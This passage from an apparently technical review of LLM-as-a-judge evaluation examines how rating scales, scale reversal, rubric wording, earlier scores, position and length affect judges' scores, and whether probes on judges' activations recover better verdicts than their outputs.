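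This narrowing reduces the spread of possible ratings for one response, whereas score compression means that different responses get the same rating. A judge that writes out its reasoning could still be certain of a 3 for one response and an 8 for another, so written reasoning doesn't explain why judges return to the same few values. But it removes much of the information that would break ties between responses with the same rating. The experiment asked only for a brief explanation, so longer reasoning may have a different effect.

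### Combining several judges

The expected score also discards information. A judge that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 3 has the same expected score as a judge that puts all its probability on 2. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) therefore combined the full distributions of several judges before computing a score.

The first experiment compared scoring methods for six small judges on five datasets. The judges' expected scores usually correlated better with human scores than their most likely ratings did. Each of the five scales, which ranged from 1–3 to 1–100, was best for at least one combination of judge and dataset, but none was best for all of them.

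Their system, JudgeMoE, then combines the probabilities p_j(k) that each judge j gives to rating k:

q(k) ∝ exp( (1/T) · Σ α_j · log p_j(k) )

A small network, trained on human scores, sets the weights α_j separately for each response. The constant T, 0.7 in the main experiments, sharpens the result. The final score is the expected score under q. Because the formula in effect multiplies probabilities, it favors ratings to which every judge gives a reasonable probability, and one judge can nearly rule out a rating by giving it a very low one. With equal weights and T = 1, a rating that gets 0.6 from one judge and 0.001 from another has a lower combined probability than a rating that gets 0.1 from both.

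On ten combinations of dataset and scale, JudgeMoE reached an average rank correlation of 0.383 with human scores, compared with 0.304 for the same formula with equal weights. The best single judge in each combination averaged 0.341, and JudgeMoE's lead over it could be due to chance. After six more combinations were added, JudgeMoE's average lead over the best single judge was 0.039 across all 16, and it was ahead in 12 of them (p = 0.009).

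The veto hurt results on translations rated from 1 to 5, where one weak judge helped lower the judges' combined correlation to 0.04, compared with 0.14 for the best single judge. Keeping only two judges and retraining raised the combined correlation to 0.16. The judges also tended to make the same mistakes (their errors had an average correlation of 0.78), which limits what any combination can achieve. In a comparison on four combinations, single larger models did better on average than JudgeMoE, with DeepSeek-V3.2 at 0.571 and Qwen2.5-72B at 0.536, against 0.497 for JudgeMoE.

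### When the probabilities are hidden

Some closed models don't provide token probabilities, so the usual substitute is to request the rating several times and average the answers. Sato and colleagues did this with ten draws per text. The temperature has to be above zero, or the judge will give the same or nearly the same rating every time. A temperature of 1 samples ratings according to the judge's own probabilities. If the judge reasons in writing before rating, each draw should include fresh reasoning, because much of the variation comes from the reasoning.

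Judges need more draws to separate responses whose expected scores are closer together. With one draw each for responses A and B in the example above, A scores higher 56% of the time, B scores higher 11% of the time, and they tie 33% of the time. With ten draws each, A's average is higher about 97% of the time. If the expected scores differed by only 0.1 instead of 0.6, the same reliability would take about 300 draws per response.

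Repeated draws can recover most of the useful information, because a user can estimate both the most likely rating and the expected score from the same set of draws. Liu and colleagues trained versions of their system with restricted access to the judges' output. The average correlation with human scores was 0.263 with only the most likely ratings, 0.310 with only the expected scores, and 0.367 with both. Adding further summaries of the probabilities, such as the judge's uncertainty, raised it only to 0.378. If two responses still tie, the user can show the judge both together and ask which is better, although the answer may depend on their order.

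## Do judges follow the meaning of a scale or its numbers?

A rating scale pairs numbers with descriptions called anchors, as in "5 = excellent". The numbers are arbitrary, since a prompt could equally define 1 as excellent. If a prompt reversed the scale this way, a judge that follows the anchors would print different numbers but reach the same verdicts. The verdicts would change if the judge associated large numbers with quality regardless of the prompt.

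### Reversing the scale

*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* uses scale reversal to tell these judges apart. The researchers had each judge score the same responses on the usual scale and on one where 1 is best, with the same criteria. They then mapped each reversed score s back to the usual scale:

restored score = lowest rating + highest rating − s

On a scale from 1 to 5, this is 6 − s, so a reversed 1 becomes a 5 and a reversed 2 becomes a 4.

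Some disagreement between the two directions is only noise, because judges don't always reproduce their own scores even at a temperature of 0. The researchers therefore ran the usual scale twice and calculated a deficit:

deficit = A_same − A_across

A_same is the share of responses that get the same score in two identical runs. A_across is the share that get the same score in both directions, after the mapping.

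On SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries with human ratings, reversing the scale affected Gemma-4-31B about four times as much as GPT-5.4. The two judges gave the same score in both directions at similar rates, 80.8% for Gemma and 81.9% for GPT-5.4, but Gemma was more consistent when the run was identical. It reproduced 97.7% of its scores, so its deficit is 0.977 − 0.808 = 0.169. GPT-5.4 reproduced 86.2%, so its deficit is 0.042 (calculated before rounding).

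These are the deficits for all seven judges on five benchmarks:

| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.169 | 0.123 | 0.333 | 0.140 | 0.222 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.077 | 0.044 | 0.124 | 0.022 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.049 | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.027 | 0.053 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.272 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
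| GPT-5-mini | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.117 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.155 | 0.000 | 0.017 |

None of the 35 deficits is negative, and 30 exceed 0.02, the researchers' allowance for noise. For 25 of those 30, the confidence interval lies entirely above zero. Exact matches are rarer on MT-Bench because it uses a ten-point scale, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

Larger models did not consistently do better. Qwen3.5-122B had a larger deficit than Qwen3.5-27B on four of the five benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the seven models, had the largest deficit on three benchmarks, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4 had small deficits on most. Differences in training may matter more than size.

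Despite the deficits, the judges do use the anchors. On MT-Bench, a judge that ignored them and gave the same number in both directions would never produce matching scores, because no whole number equals 11 minus itself. Gemma's scores matched 62% of the time and GPT-4o-mini's 50%. The researchers counted only exact matches, though, so the remaining cases could be one-point shifts, which would suggest a change in strictness, or complete inversions, which would suggest that the judge had misread the scale.

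The deficit also depends on the criterion. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on consistency, which a judge can check against the article. Their largest was on coherence or relevance, which require a more general impression. The researchers suggest that checkable criteria are more robust, but safety was the second most affected category on BiGGen Bench even though its criteria are fairly explicit.

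### Does averaging both directions help?

One remedy is to score each response in both directions and average the results. Compared with a single ordinary run, this raised the correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark, and accuracy on pairs of responses in 17 of 21. The gains were small, at most 0.04 in correlation and 3.3 percentage points in accuracy.

Much of this gain may come from having two scores. An average is less noisy than a single score, and it allows half points, which break ties. In an appendix, the researchers compare the mixed average with the average of two ordinary runs and the average of two reversed runs, using the four open-weight judges. The mixed average was not clearly better than both in any of the 20 combinations. Averaging over directions saves the user from choosing a scale arbitrarily, but there is little evidence that it makes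 a judge more accurate than repeating the same prompt does.

### Is a reversed scale just unfamiliar?

People also have trouble with reversed scales. Kyung, Thomas and Krishna (2017), in *When Bigger Is Better (and When It Is Not)*, told 221 Americans the quality ratings of 15 products and asked what they would pay for each. Each step up in quality added $0.54 to the price when 5 was the best rating, but only $0.44 when 1 was the best. The participants had passed a test on the meaning of the ratings before they started, and the analysis excluded the few who failed a second test at the end. In this and a similar experiment, the effect did not fade over the 15 judgments.

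A judge can therefore have a deficit even if it understands the rubric. These participants knew what the numbers meant, but a lifelong habit still weakened their response to them. The comparison with LLM judges is loose because the participants were reading ratings, while a judge produces them.

In the reversal test, GPT-4o-mini's scores were almost as repeatable on the reversed scale as on the ordinary one, so extra noise from confusion about the reversed scale explains little of the disagreement between the two. On part of SummEval, its scores matched in 90.2% of cases across two ordinary runs, 86.6% across two reversed runs, and only 65.0% between an ordinary and a reversed run.

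The appendix gives no sign that reversing the scale made the four open-weight judges less accurate, as confusion should also have done. Subtracting its published differences from one another shows that two reversed runs agreed with the reference labels better than two ordinary runs in 10 of the 20 combinations, and worse in the other 10. On RewardBench, Gemma was about 2.7 points more accurate with the reversed scale, despite a deficit of 0.222. Reversal changed many of these judges' scores without making them worse overall. It may have altered how strict the judges were or how widely they spread their ratings.

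A better test would use scales on which low numbers customarily mean high quality. In Germany, lower school grades are better, and reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) score grant applications from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor). Researchers could have judges grade texts of known quality in these settings and in ordinary ones, using both directions each time, and measure how far the restored scores of good and bad texts differ. If unfamiliarity is the problem, the gap should be larger in the customary direction, which is low-is-better for German grades and NIH reviews. If judges tie quality to large numbers regardless of context, the gap should be larger on high-is-better scales in every setting. Kyung and colleagues report that in people the effect depends on cultural norms.

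A second test could have the judge write the anchor, such as "good", just before the number, to show where the error occurs. If the word stays the same in both directions of the scale but the number doesn't match it, the judge followed the rubric's meaning but converted the word to the wrong number. If the word changes, the numbering has affected the judgment itself.

### Rubric order, score labels and reference answers

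Other details of a rubric should not affect the verdict either. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* changes the order in which the prompt lists the five levels, and replaces the digits with letters or Roman numerals. It also tests adding a reference answer that the prompt labels as worth a 5. The baseline prompt lists the levels from 1 to 5 and has no reference answer. The table shows how many scores differed from the baseline on BiGGen Bench, in percent:

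| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 28.6 | 46.2 | 31.0 |
| Levels in random order | 22.6 | 30.9 | 26.1 | 34.9 | 28.0 |
| Letters A to E | 18.2 | 19.9 | 25.1 | 30.5 | 25.4 |
| Roman numerals | 16.5 | 19.5 | 28.9 | 33.0 | 21.8 |
| Reference answer scored 5 | 45.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 36.5 | 35.4 |

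Most of these changes were small. Listing the levels from 5 to 1 moved GPT-4o's scores by 0.29 points on average, counting those that stayed the same. The scores that did change moved by about 1.2 points on average.

The percentages also include an unknown amount of noise, because the researchers did not repeat the baseline prompt. In the scale-reversal experiments on the same benchmark, identical runs gave different results for 3% of responses with Gemma-4-31B and 19% with GPT-5-mini. Noise of that size could explain much of the effect of letters and numerals.

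The changed scores were not necessarily worse. GPT-4o's rank correlation with human ratings on BiGGen Bench was 0.567 at baseline and between 0.563 and 0.595 with the other orders and labels. The random order gave the highest correlation, but the researchers advise against it because it usually worsened the other judges' results.

A reference answer tells the judge what a good response contains, so it should change some scores. Giving judges a reference with full marks consistently produced some of the highest correlations with human ratings. Bias was clearer with references scored 1 to 4, when DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen judges tended to give responses scores similar to the reference's. However, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had written a separate reference for each score, so either the number or the text could have caused this bias. Attaching different scores to the same reference would show which.

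### Shifting and stretching the range

The ranges 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7 all have five steps, so a judge that follows the meaning of the steps should do equally well on each. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) compared these ranges using SummEval. For coherence, the rank correlation between Llama-3.1-8B's scores and human ratings was 0.43 on the 3–7 range but only 0.26 on 2–6. Qwen2.5-14B did best on 1–5 (0.47) and worst on 2–6 (0.31).

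Bias toward particular digits seems to be partly responsible. On the 2–6 range, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models mostly gave a 2, the lowest rating. On the 0–4 range, they also gave 2 the highest logit, although it is the middle rating there and human raters most often chose 3. The models were apparently biased toward the digit 2 rather than toward a position on the scale.

Fujinuma corrected for this with contrastive decoding. It works like Asato and colleagues' random-number correction but estimates the bias from a smaller model of the same family. Each rating gets an adjusted value:

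log p_main − λ · log p_small

Here p_main and p_small are the probabilities that the judge and the smaller model assign to the rating, and λ is again the strength of the correction. Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.5 to a rating of 2 and 0.4 to a rating of 3, while the smaller model assigns them 0.8 and 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the adjusted values are −0.58 and 0.24, so the judge's rating changes from 2 to 3.

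The correction raised Qwen2.5-14B's average correlation across the four ranges from 0.39 to 0.44, with most of the gain on 2–6 and 3–7. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's average from 0.34 to 0.38 but lowered the correlation slightly on two ranges. For the correction to work, the smaller assistant model must share the judge's bias but not much of its ability. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the assistant for Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation on the 1–5 range fell to 0.28, because the correction also penalised good ratings.

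Changing the length of the scale has a smaller effect. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six LLM judges and twelve graduate students rate 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They allowed fractions on every scale, such as 3.5 out of 5. Agreement between the judges' average and the students' average, where 1 means identical scores, was 0.853 on 0–5, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

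This only weakly supports always using 0–5. The students also agreed least with one another on 0–10, so the judges may not be the only cause of the dip there. The best scale also varied by task. On MT-Bench, 0–10 did best (0.570, against 0.517 for 0–5), although each task had only 25 items in this comparison.

The judges' own scores were less consistent across scales on open-ended tasks. After converting the scores to a common range, Li and colleagues found an average agreement of about 0.94 for sentence similarity but only 0.74 for MT-Bench. Some of the disagreement may be random because they sampled at a temperature of 1, but it is unclear how much without repeated runs on the same scale.

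More recent models are usually less sensitive to the range. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* tests ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on four scales. With all scores converted to a 1–7 range, changing the scale moved a judge's average toxicity score by 0.19 points on average and 0.93 at most. Without the −3 to 3 scale, the average shift was only 0.07. The researchers think that judges treat zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint between harmless and extremely toxic. Describing every point on the scale in the prompt reduced the problem, so explicit descriptions can partly override a number's usual meaning.

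The finer scales in this study, 0–1 and 0–100, had an average bias of 0.08 points, compared with 0.15 for the coarser ones. But the coarser group includes the −3 to 3 scale, so the difference may have little to do with the number of steps.

### An earlier score in the prompt

Systems that revise a text until it passes often leave the judge's previous score in the prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a score affects the next one. Eight judges rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One prompt gave no history, another described the text as a revision, and a third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number from 0 to just under 4, unrelated to the text's quality.

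Seven of the eight judges gave lower ratings with the full history than with none. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ratings dropped by an average of 0.71 points, and it passed the texts 22 percentage points less often. The average drop was 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change.

In psychology, anchoring means that people's estimates shift towards a number they have just seen. If LLM judges did the same, an earlier score of 1.0 should lower their rating more than one of 3.9. For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's probability of giving a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7% to nearly 100% when it was shown an earlier score, and the size of that score made almost no difference. For one summary, however, the rating rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score.

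A warning to disregard the history removed this dependence on the earlier score for the summary, but the total drop was still 0.46 points, compared with 0.43 without the warning. Written reasoning increased the drop to 0.63. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from the presence of a failed attempt in the prompt, whatever its score. It would be reasonable to take that attempt into account if the history were real, and nothing in the prompt suggested that it wasn't.

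Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't isolate the effect of the number, because the full history also adds an attempt number and changes the layout. A control prompt with the same layout and an irrelevant number would help. So would a test with earlier scores above the pass mark, which should raise ratings if judges are anchoring.

An earlier verdict can also sway a judge that chooses between labels. On 219 marketing messages that an older classifier had labelled correctly, GPT-4.1 was right 76.3% of the time without a history and 68.5% when the prompt included a wrong label as the earlier verdict. With the warning added, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt included the wrong label. But the same warning failed on the numerical ratings, so it is safer to leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt when the judge doesn't need them.

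## Do a judge's internals hold a better judgment than its output?

When a judge prefers the worse of two responses, it may lack the information to choose correctly, or its activations may contain that information even though its verdict doesn't reflect it. In the second case, a user could get better judgments from the same model without retraining it.

Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for such a gap in 64 open-weight evaluators with 0.36 to 405 billion parameters, using 14 datasets. Fifty are judges used in all the main comparisons, nine are reward models, and five are judges too large to edit. They also edited the activations of 41 of the 50 judges to see which edits change a verdict.

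### Judges that do worse than guessing

The clearest gap appeared on LLMBar, a benchmark that pairs each instruction with two responses, one of which human annotators judged to follow it better. In its adversarial part, the worse response looks better, often because it is longer or more polished. The median judge picked the right response in 89% of easy pairs. On the adversarial pairs, the judges' mean accuracy was 48.3% with the responses in one order, and 45.6% when the researchers averaged both orders to cancel position bias. Averaging the orders lowered accuracy because position bias had partly masked a preference for longer responses.

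Mukherjee and Sitaram then trained two kinds of probe to predict the human labels from each judge's activations, and tested them on pairs left out of training. The lens probe learns one weight for each layer's provisional verdict, as given by the logit lens, and reached 75.8%. The residual-stream probe uses the activations themselves, compressed to 48 numbers with PCA, and reached 84.6%.

However, a rule that always prefers the shorter response scores 79.9% on the same pairs, because the benchmark's designers usually made the longer response the worse one. Activations encode length, so a probe trained on the labels could learn to prefer shorter responses and beat the judges by 34 points without learning anything about quality.

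The researchers controlled for this in two ways. First, they used a linear formula to predict each activation from nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and trained the probe on what the formula couldn't predict. The probe's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 68.6%, still well above the 50.7% that the same procedure gave with shuffled labels. Second, because a linear formula can miss some of the effect of length, they tested a subset of pairs balanced for length. The probe's accuracy on these pairs was 68.4%, compared with 48.2% for the judge's verdict.

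The gap that length can't explain is therefore about 20 points instead of 39. Part of it may come from unmeasured surface features, such as tone. But the first control also removes any real difference in quality that correlates with length, so it may understate what the activations contain.

### When does a probe help?

These are the results for the 50 judges on eight benchmarks of response pairs, in percent. "Length only" is a classifier that uses only the lengths of the two responses.

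| Benchmark | Length only | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Lens probe | Residual-stream probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 84.0 | 90.7 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 48.3 | 45.6 | 75.8 | 84.6 |
| RewardBench, easy | 77 | 69.0 | 81.5 | 86.8 | 87.9 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 75.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 54.8 |
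| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 64.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 56.3 | 55.5 |

The lens probe's headline average gain of 11.7 points is measured against the verdict from one order. But the probe uses activations from both orders, so the verdict averaged over both is a fairer baseline. Against that baseline, the average gain is 6.9 points, and only 1.5 without the first two benchmarks.

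Mukherjee and Sitaram propose using the length-only accuracy, which they call the surface-confound score, to decide whether a probe is worth training. Computing it requires a small labelled sample but no access to activations. Across the eight benchmarks, the score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the lens probe's gain over the one-order verdict. As a rule of thumb, they suggest using a probe when the score is above about 0.75 and averaging the two orders otherwise. A second run with a different random seed gave nearly the same result, but it used the same eight benchmarks, so the rule has not yet been tested on new ones.

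Part of this correlation is built in, because a probe trained on labels can exploit length and so should gain most where length predicts the labels. On RewardBench 2, the length-only classifier beats both probes, and after the researchers removed the surface features, the probe's lead over shuffled labels was only 8.6 points. A high score therefore marks benchmarks where judges go wrong, but also benchmarks where a probe can do well by learning an artefact. Much of the gain will probably disappear on new data without the artefact.

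The same doubt applies to their experiment using the probe to label training data. They trained a small language model on LLMBar pairs and tested which response it preferred in 80 other pairs. It chose correctly in 78.7% after training on the probe's labels, 46.3% after training on the judge's verdicts, and 82.5% after training on human labels. But always preferring the shorter response would score about 80%, so the model may have learned little more than to prefer shorter responses.

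Simpler remedies work about as well as the lens probe when length doesn't predict the labels. Across six judges and four benchmarks, with 256 labelled pairs per benchmark, the probe averaged 68.2%, compared with 60.0% for averaging both orders and 61.7% for a prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position. The probe's whole lead came from LLMBar and RewardBench 2. On JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena, it trailed these remedies by 1 to 5 points.

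### Does a correct verdict get lost on the way?

The experiments on the 41 judges give little support to the idea that a judge reaches the right verdict halfway through the network and loses it later. If that happened, reading the middle layers should recover the verdict.

Patching could flip a typical verdict at 0.58 of the network's depth, but the verdict was not readable with the logit lens until 0.91. The researchers took the patches from a run on the same two responses in the opposite order and tried ten depths, one at a time. Patching worked at an earlier depth than the lens in 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, although the exact depths are uncertain with only ten tested and 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

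However, the patch carries over whatever verdict the judge was going to give, right or wrong. It shows where the decision becomes fixed, but not whether a better decision existed there.

On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the logit lens gave the wrong verdict at every depth, and averaging its readings over all layers gave 46.1% accuracy, no better than the final output. The lens could miss a correct verdict represented in a form it can't decode, but the simplest interpretation is that these judges never reached the right verdict, even though a trained probe could work it out from their activations. Removing a direction associated with length from the activations eliminated the judges' length bias but did not improve their agreement with people. This fits the same interpretation, because agreement should have improved if the bias had merely been masking a correct verdict.

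In reward models, a middle layer had a correlation of up to 0.355 with human labels, compared with 0.055 for the reward itself. Because the reward barely tracked the human labels, this result may generalize poorly to reward models in normal use.

### Combining the layers without a probe

A rating from 1 to 5 leaves more room for improvement than a choice between two responses, because the output can be too coarse as well as wrong. Lai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tried to improve such ratings with a method called LAGER. It applies the logit lens at every layer and adds up the logits for each rating s:

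z(s) = Σ w_l · z_l(s)

Here z_l(s) is the logit for score s at layer l, and w_l is that layer's weight. A softmax turns the totals into probabilities, and the final score is the expected value of s under those probabilities. In one version every layer has the same weight, so the method uses no human labels. In the other, the researchers tuned the weights on 1,000 rated examples from one dataset and kept them fixed for every benchmark.

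The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings for judges that gave a score without written reasoning, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Judge | Most likely rating | Expected score, last layer | All layers, equal weights | All layers, tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| InternLM3 8B | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
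| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

A fair test compares a judge's internals with the expected score from its last layer, not with its printed rating. For Llama-3.1 8B, nearly half of LAGER's gain over the printed rating comes from using the expected score, and the rest comes from using the other layers. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) likewise compares internal signals with a judge's probabilities for "yes" and "no" instead of its printed answer.

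Equal weights clearly raised the correlation for three judges, made almost no difference for two and lowered it for InternLM3. The gains can't come from learning human labels, because this version of LAGER doesn't use any.

These gains may not come from a better judgment either. Adding the weaker readings of earlier layers tends to flatten the probabilities, which can make the expected score more sensitive to small differences. An ablation on two judges and two benchmarks suggests this. With the layers combined but the most likely rating used instead of the expected score, Mistral 7B's correlations stayed at about 0.27, and InternLM3's fell from 0.42 and 0.39 to 0.37 on both benchmarks. The other layers helped only when the score could take values between whole numbers. Raising the temperature of the last layer's probabilities before computing the expected score would show how much of the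 gain comes from flattening alone.

LAGER also helps less when the judge writes out its reasoning first. The tuned version's average gain over the expected score was then about 0.03, compared with 0.07 without the reasoning. On EQ-Bench, where three of the judges rated the intensity of characters' emotions from 1 to 9, the gain was between 0.004 and 0.017.

### Why did internals fail on other single ratings?

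Mukherjee and Sitaram found that probing a judge's internals had no advantage over using its output when the judge rated one response at a time. They tested this on two datasets of text in Indian languages that people had scored with rubrics. They attribute the result to the format, because a judge that sees only one response can't favour the longer or the first one, so its output has less bias for a probe to correct.

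Their numbers don't support a conclusion that strong. The average correlation between the judges' own scores and the human scores was −0.006 on one set and 0.013 on the other. The probes' correlations were 0.017 and −0.053. Nothing the researchers tried could predict these human scores, and each set contained only 80. Such a test can't show whether activations improve on a judge's score that does correlate with human scores. In the experiments by Lai and colleagues, the judges' scores did correlate with human scores, and two of the benchmarks had about 2,000 examples each.

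To reconcile the findings, Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest that reading activations helps whenever the error arises at the output stage, for example from length bias or badly calibrated rating probabilities. This fits the results of Girrbach and colleagues, whose probes for single ratings did best relative to the expected score when the judge's rating probabilities were uninformative. But the suggestion is hard to test, because any gain from reading activations could be taken as evidence that the error arose at the output stage. For pairs of responses, researchers can use the surface-confound score to predict in advance whether reading activations will help. Single ratings would need a similar measure, perhaps how often the judge puts nearly all its probability on one value.

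### Does a probe reveal a judgment or learn one?

Most probes have an advantage over the judge because researchers train them on human labels. If a probe is more accurate than the judge's verdict, it may have learned what the annotators preferred from features that the judge never used in its verdict. A control probe trained on shuffled labels doesn't rule this out, because the comparison shows only that the activations contain relevant information.

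*JudgeBreak*, a 2026 benchmark with 95 evaluation settings, shows how much labels can contribute. Probes on Qwen3-32B averaged 78.1%, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model or a GPT-5.4 judge without examples, and came first in 43 settings. The largest gap was on creative writing annotated by experts, where the probes scored 96% and reward models 11% to 15%. The reward models could still tell these texts apart, since reversing their choices would make them right 85% to 89% of the time. Most of what they lacked was knowledge of which kind of writing the experts preferred, which the probes got from the labels. Because the comparison involves different models, it can't show whether GPT-5.4 or the reward models had better judgments in their own activations than in their outputs. When annotators disagreed with one another, every method stayed near chance.

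In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V3 rated solutions to maths and science problems from 1 to 5 on qualities such as logic and fluency. The researchers gave the same grading prompts to models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and trained small classifiers on those models' activations to predict DeepSeek's ratings. The classifiers, part of a method called INSPECTOR, predicted them much better than the small models' written ratings did, typically with fewer than 100 training examples per rating. Li and colleagues conclude that evaluating text takes less capacity than generating it. Their results show that a small model's activations contain enough information for a trained classifier to imitate DeepSeek's ratings. They don't show that the small model itself had reached the same judgments, or that DeepSeek's ratings were correct.

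#### The same labels used for fine-tuning

Comparing a probe with a judge fine-tuned on the same labels removes the probe's unfair advantage. Such comparisons have given mixed results.

Mukherjee and Sitaram measured average accuracy across four judges and three benchmarks, with 256 labels. It was 55.0% for the verdict, 63.4% for the lens probe and 72.4% for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the model. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the probe was less accurate (59.2%) than the unmodified judge (66.7%).

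With 3,349 labels and a 24-billion-parameter judge, the probe was 75.3% accurate, compared with 70.0% for the original judge and 65.9% for the judge after full fine-tuning. But the researchers fine-tuned with default settings, and most of the drop in accuracy came from safety pairs. Without those pairs, fine-tuning raised the judge's accuracy from 69.0% to 71.5%, and the probe reached 78.1%.

In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found an advantage for probes. With 5,000 labels, probes on three Gemma 2 models agreed with human raters more often than the same models did after LoRA or full fine-tuning.

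The lens probe for the 24-billion-parameter judge has only 41 adjustable numbers, while full fine-tuning adjusts 23.6 billion. A probe that small can't learn much about good writing from its labels. It can only reweight what the layers already provide, so its success is evidence that the layers contain useful information in a simple form. However, it can give some layers negative weights, so it could learn from the labels that a certain pattern of provisional verdicts predicts a wrong final verdict, without finding a correct one inside the judge.

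#### Probes without labels

The best answer to the objection is a probe that never sees a label. Maiya and colleagues built one as follows:

1. They wrote out each comparison twice. One version ended by stating that the better response was Choice 1, and the other that it was Choice 2. They recorded the activations at the final "1" or "2".
2. From each activation vector they subtracted the average for all prompts with the same ending, which removes the effect of the digit itself. They then took the difference between the two versions.
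3. They used PCA to find the direction along which these differences varied most.

If the strongest remaining contrast is whether the model represents the stated choice as right, the direction PCA finds will separate good choices from bad ones. PCA doesn't show which end of that direction means "right". Someone still has to determine that, but doing so takes far less information than training a probe.

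Across 15 models and six datasets on text quality and common sense, this probe agreed with the correct or human-preferred answers more often than the models' prompted answers did, even when the prompted answers were averaged over both orders. The only exception was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. On MT-Bench, probes trained with and without labels did about equally well.

The label-free probes also carried over better to new tasks. Maiya and colleagues trained probes for Llama 3.1 70B on each of the six datasets and tested them on the other five. On any one test set, the label-free probes had F1 scores within 0.01 of one another (where 1 is perfect), whichever dataset they were trained on. The probes trained with labels scored lower than the label-free probes in 22 of the 30 combinations of training and test set. On CaTeRS, for example, where the task is to order events in a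 story, the probes trained with labels scored between 0.62 and 0.77, while the label-free probes all scored 0.78.

Mukherjee and Sitaram had similar trouble with probes trained on labels. One trained on LLMBar lost 29 points on RewardBench 2, and probes trained on seven benchmarks beat the judges' verdicts on the eighth in only one of eight cases. A probe that had found a judge's general representation of quality should do better, so these probes evidently learned a good deal that was specific to each benchmark's labels.

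Probes trained on ordinary examples can still help on misleading ones. Maiya and colleagues trained probes on LLMBar's ordinary pairs and tested them on its adversarial pairs, where the superficially better response is wrong. For Llama 3.1 70B, the probes lost accuracy, but less than the prompted answers did on all but one of the adversarial subsets. Labels from ordinary pairs couldn't have taught the probes to prefer the response that looks worse, so this result is better evidence that the model's internals hold useful information about quality than the success of a probe trained on the adversarial pairs would be.

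The judge may not use that information. Maiya and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the last token's activations at every layer and had the models judge MT-Bench again. The models' F1 scores changed by no more than 0.03 for both kinds of probe. Other directions may carry the same information, so removing one has little effect. Alternatively, because the researchers recorded the activations after the prompt had stated a choice, the direction may represent the model's response to that choice, while the model uses something else to produce its own verdict.

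A judge may therefore be better at recognising a good verdict than at giving one. The label-free probe's result would then be evidence of a better judgment, but one that the model forms only after seeing the answer. To help separate this from a general ability to represent text, researchers could train the same probes on a model that reads both responses but isn't asked to compare them. If those probes did just as well, the information would come mostly from reading the responses rather than from judging them.

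## How do position and length change the score?

Some of a judge's wrong verdicts come from features unrelated to quality. A judge has position bias if its verdict depends on where a response appears in the prompt. It has length bias, or verbosity bias, if it favours longer (or shorter) responses even when the extra words add nothing. Researchers test for position bias by swapping the order of two responses, and for length bias by padding one of them without adding content.

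### Measuring position bias

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, showed four small judges the same pairs of responses in both orders. The judges changed which response they preferred on 32% to 50% of pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark of hard pairs with a clear right answer, and on 17% to 38% of pairs from MT-Bench. Repeating 100 pairs in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the order of the responses changed 19 to 47, so the changes came from the order and not from randomness in the output.

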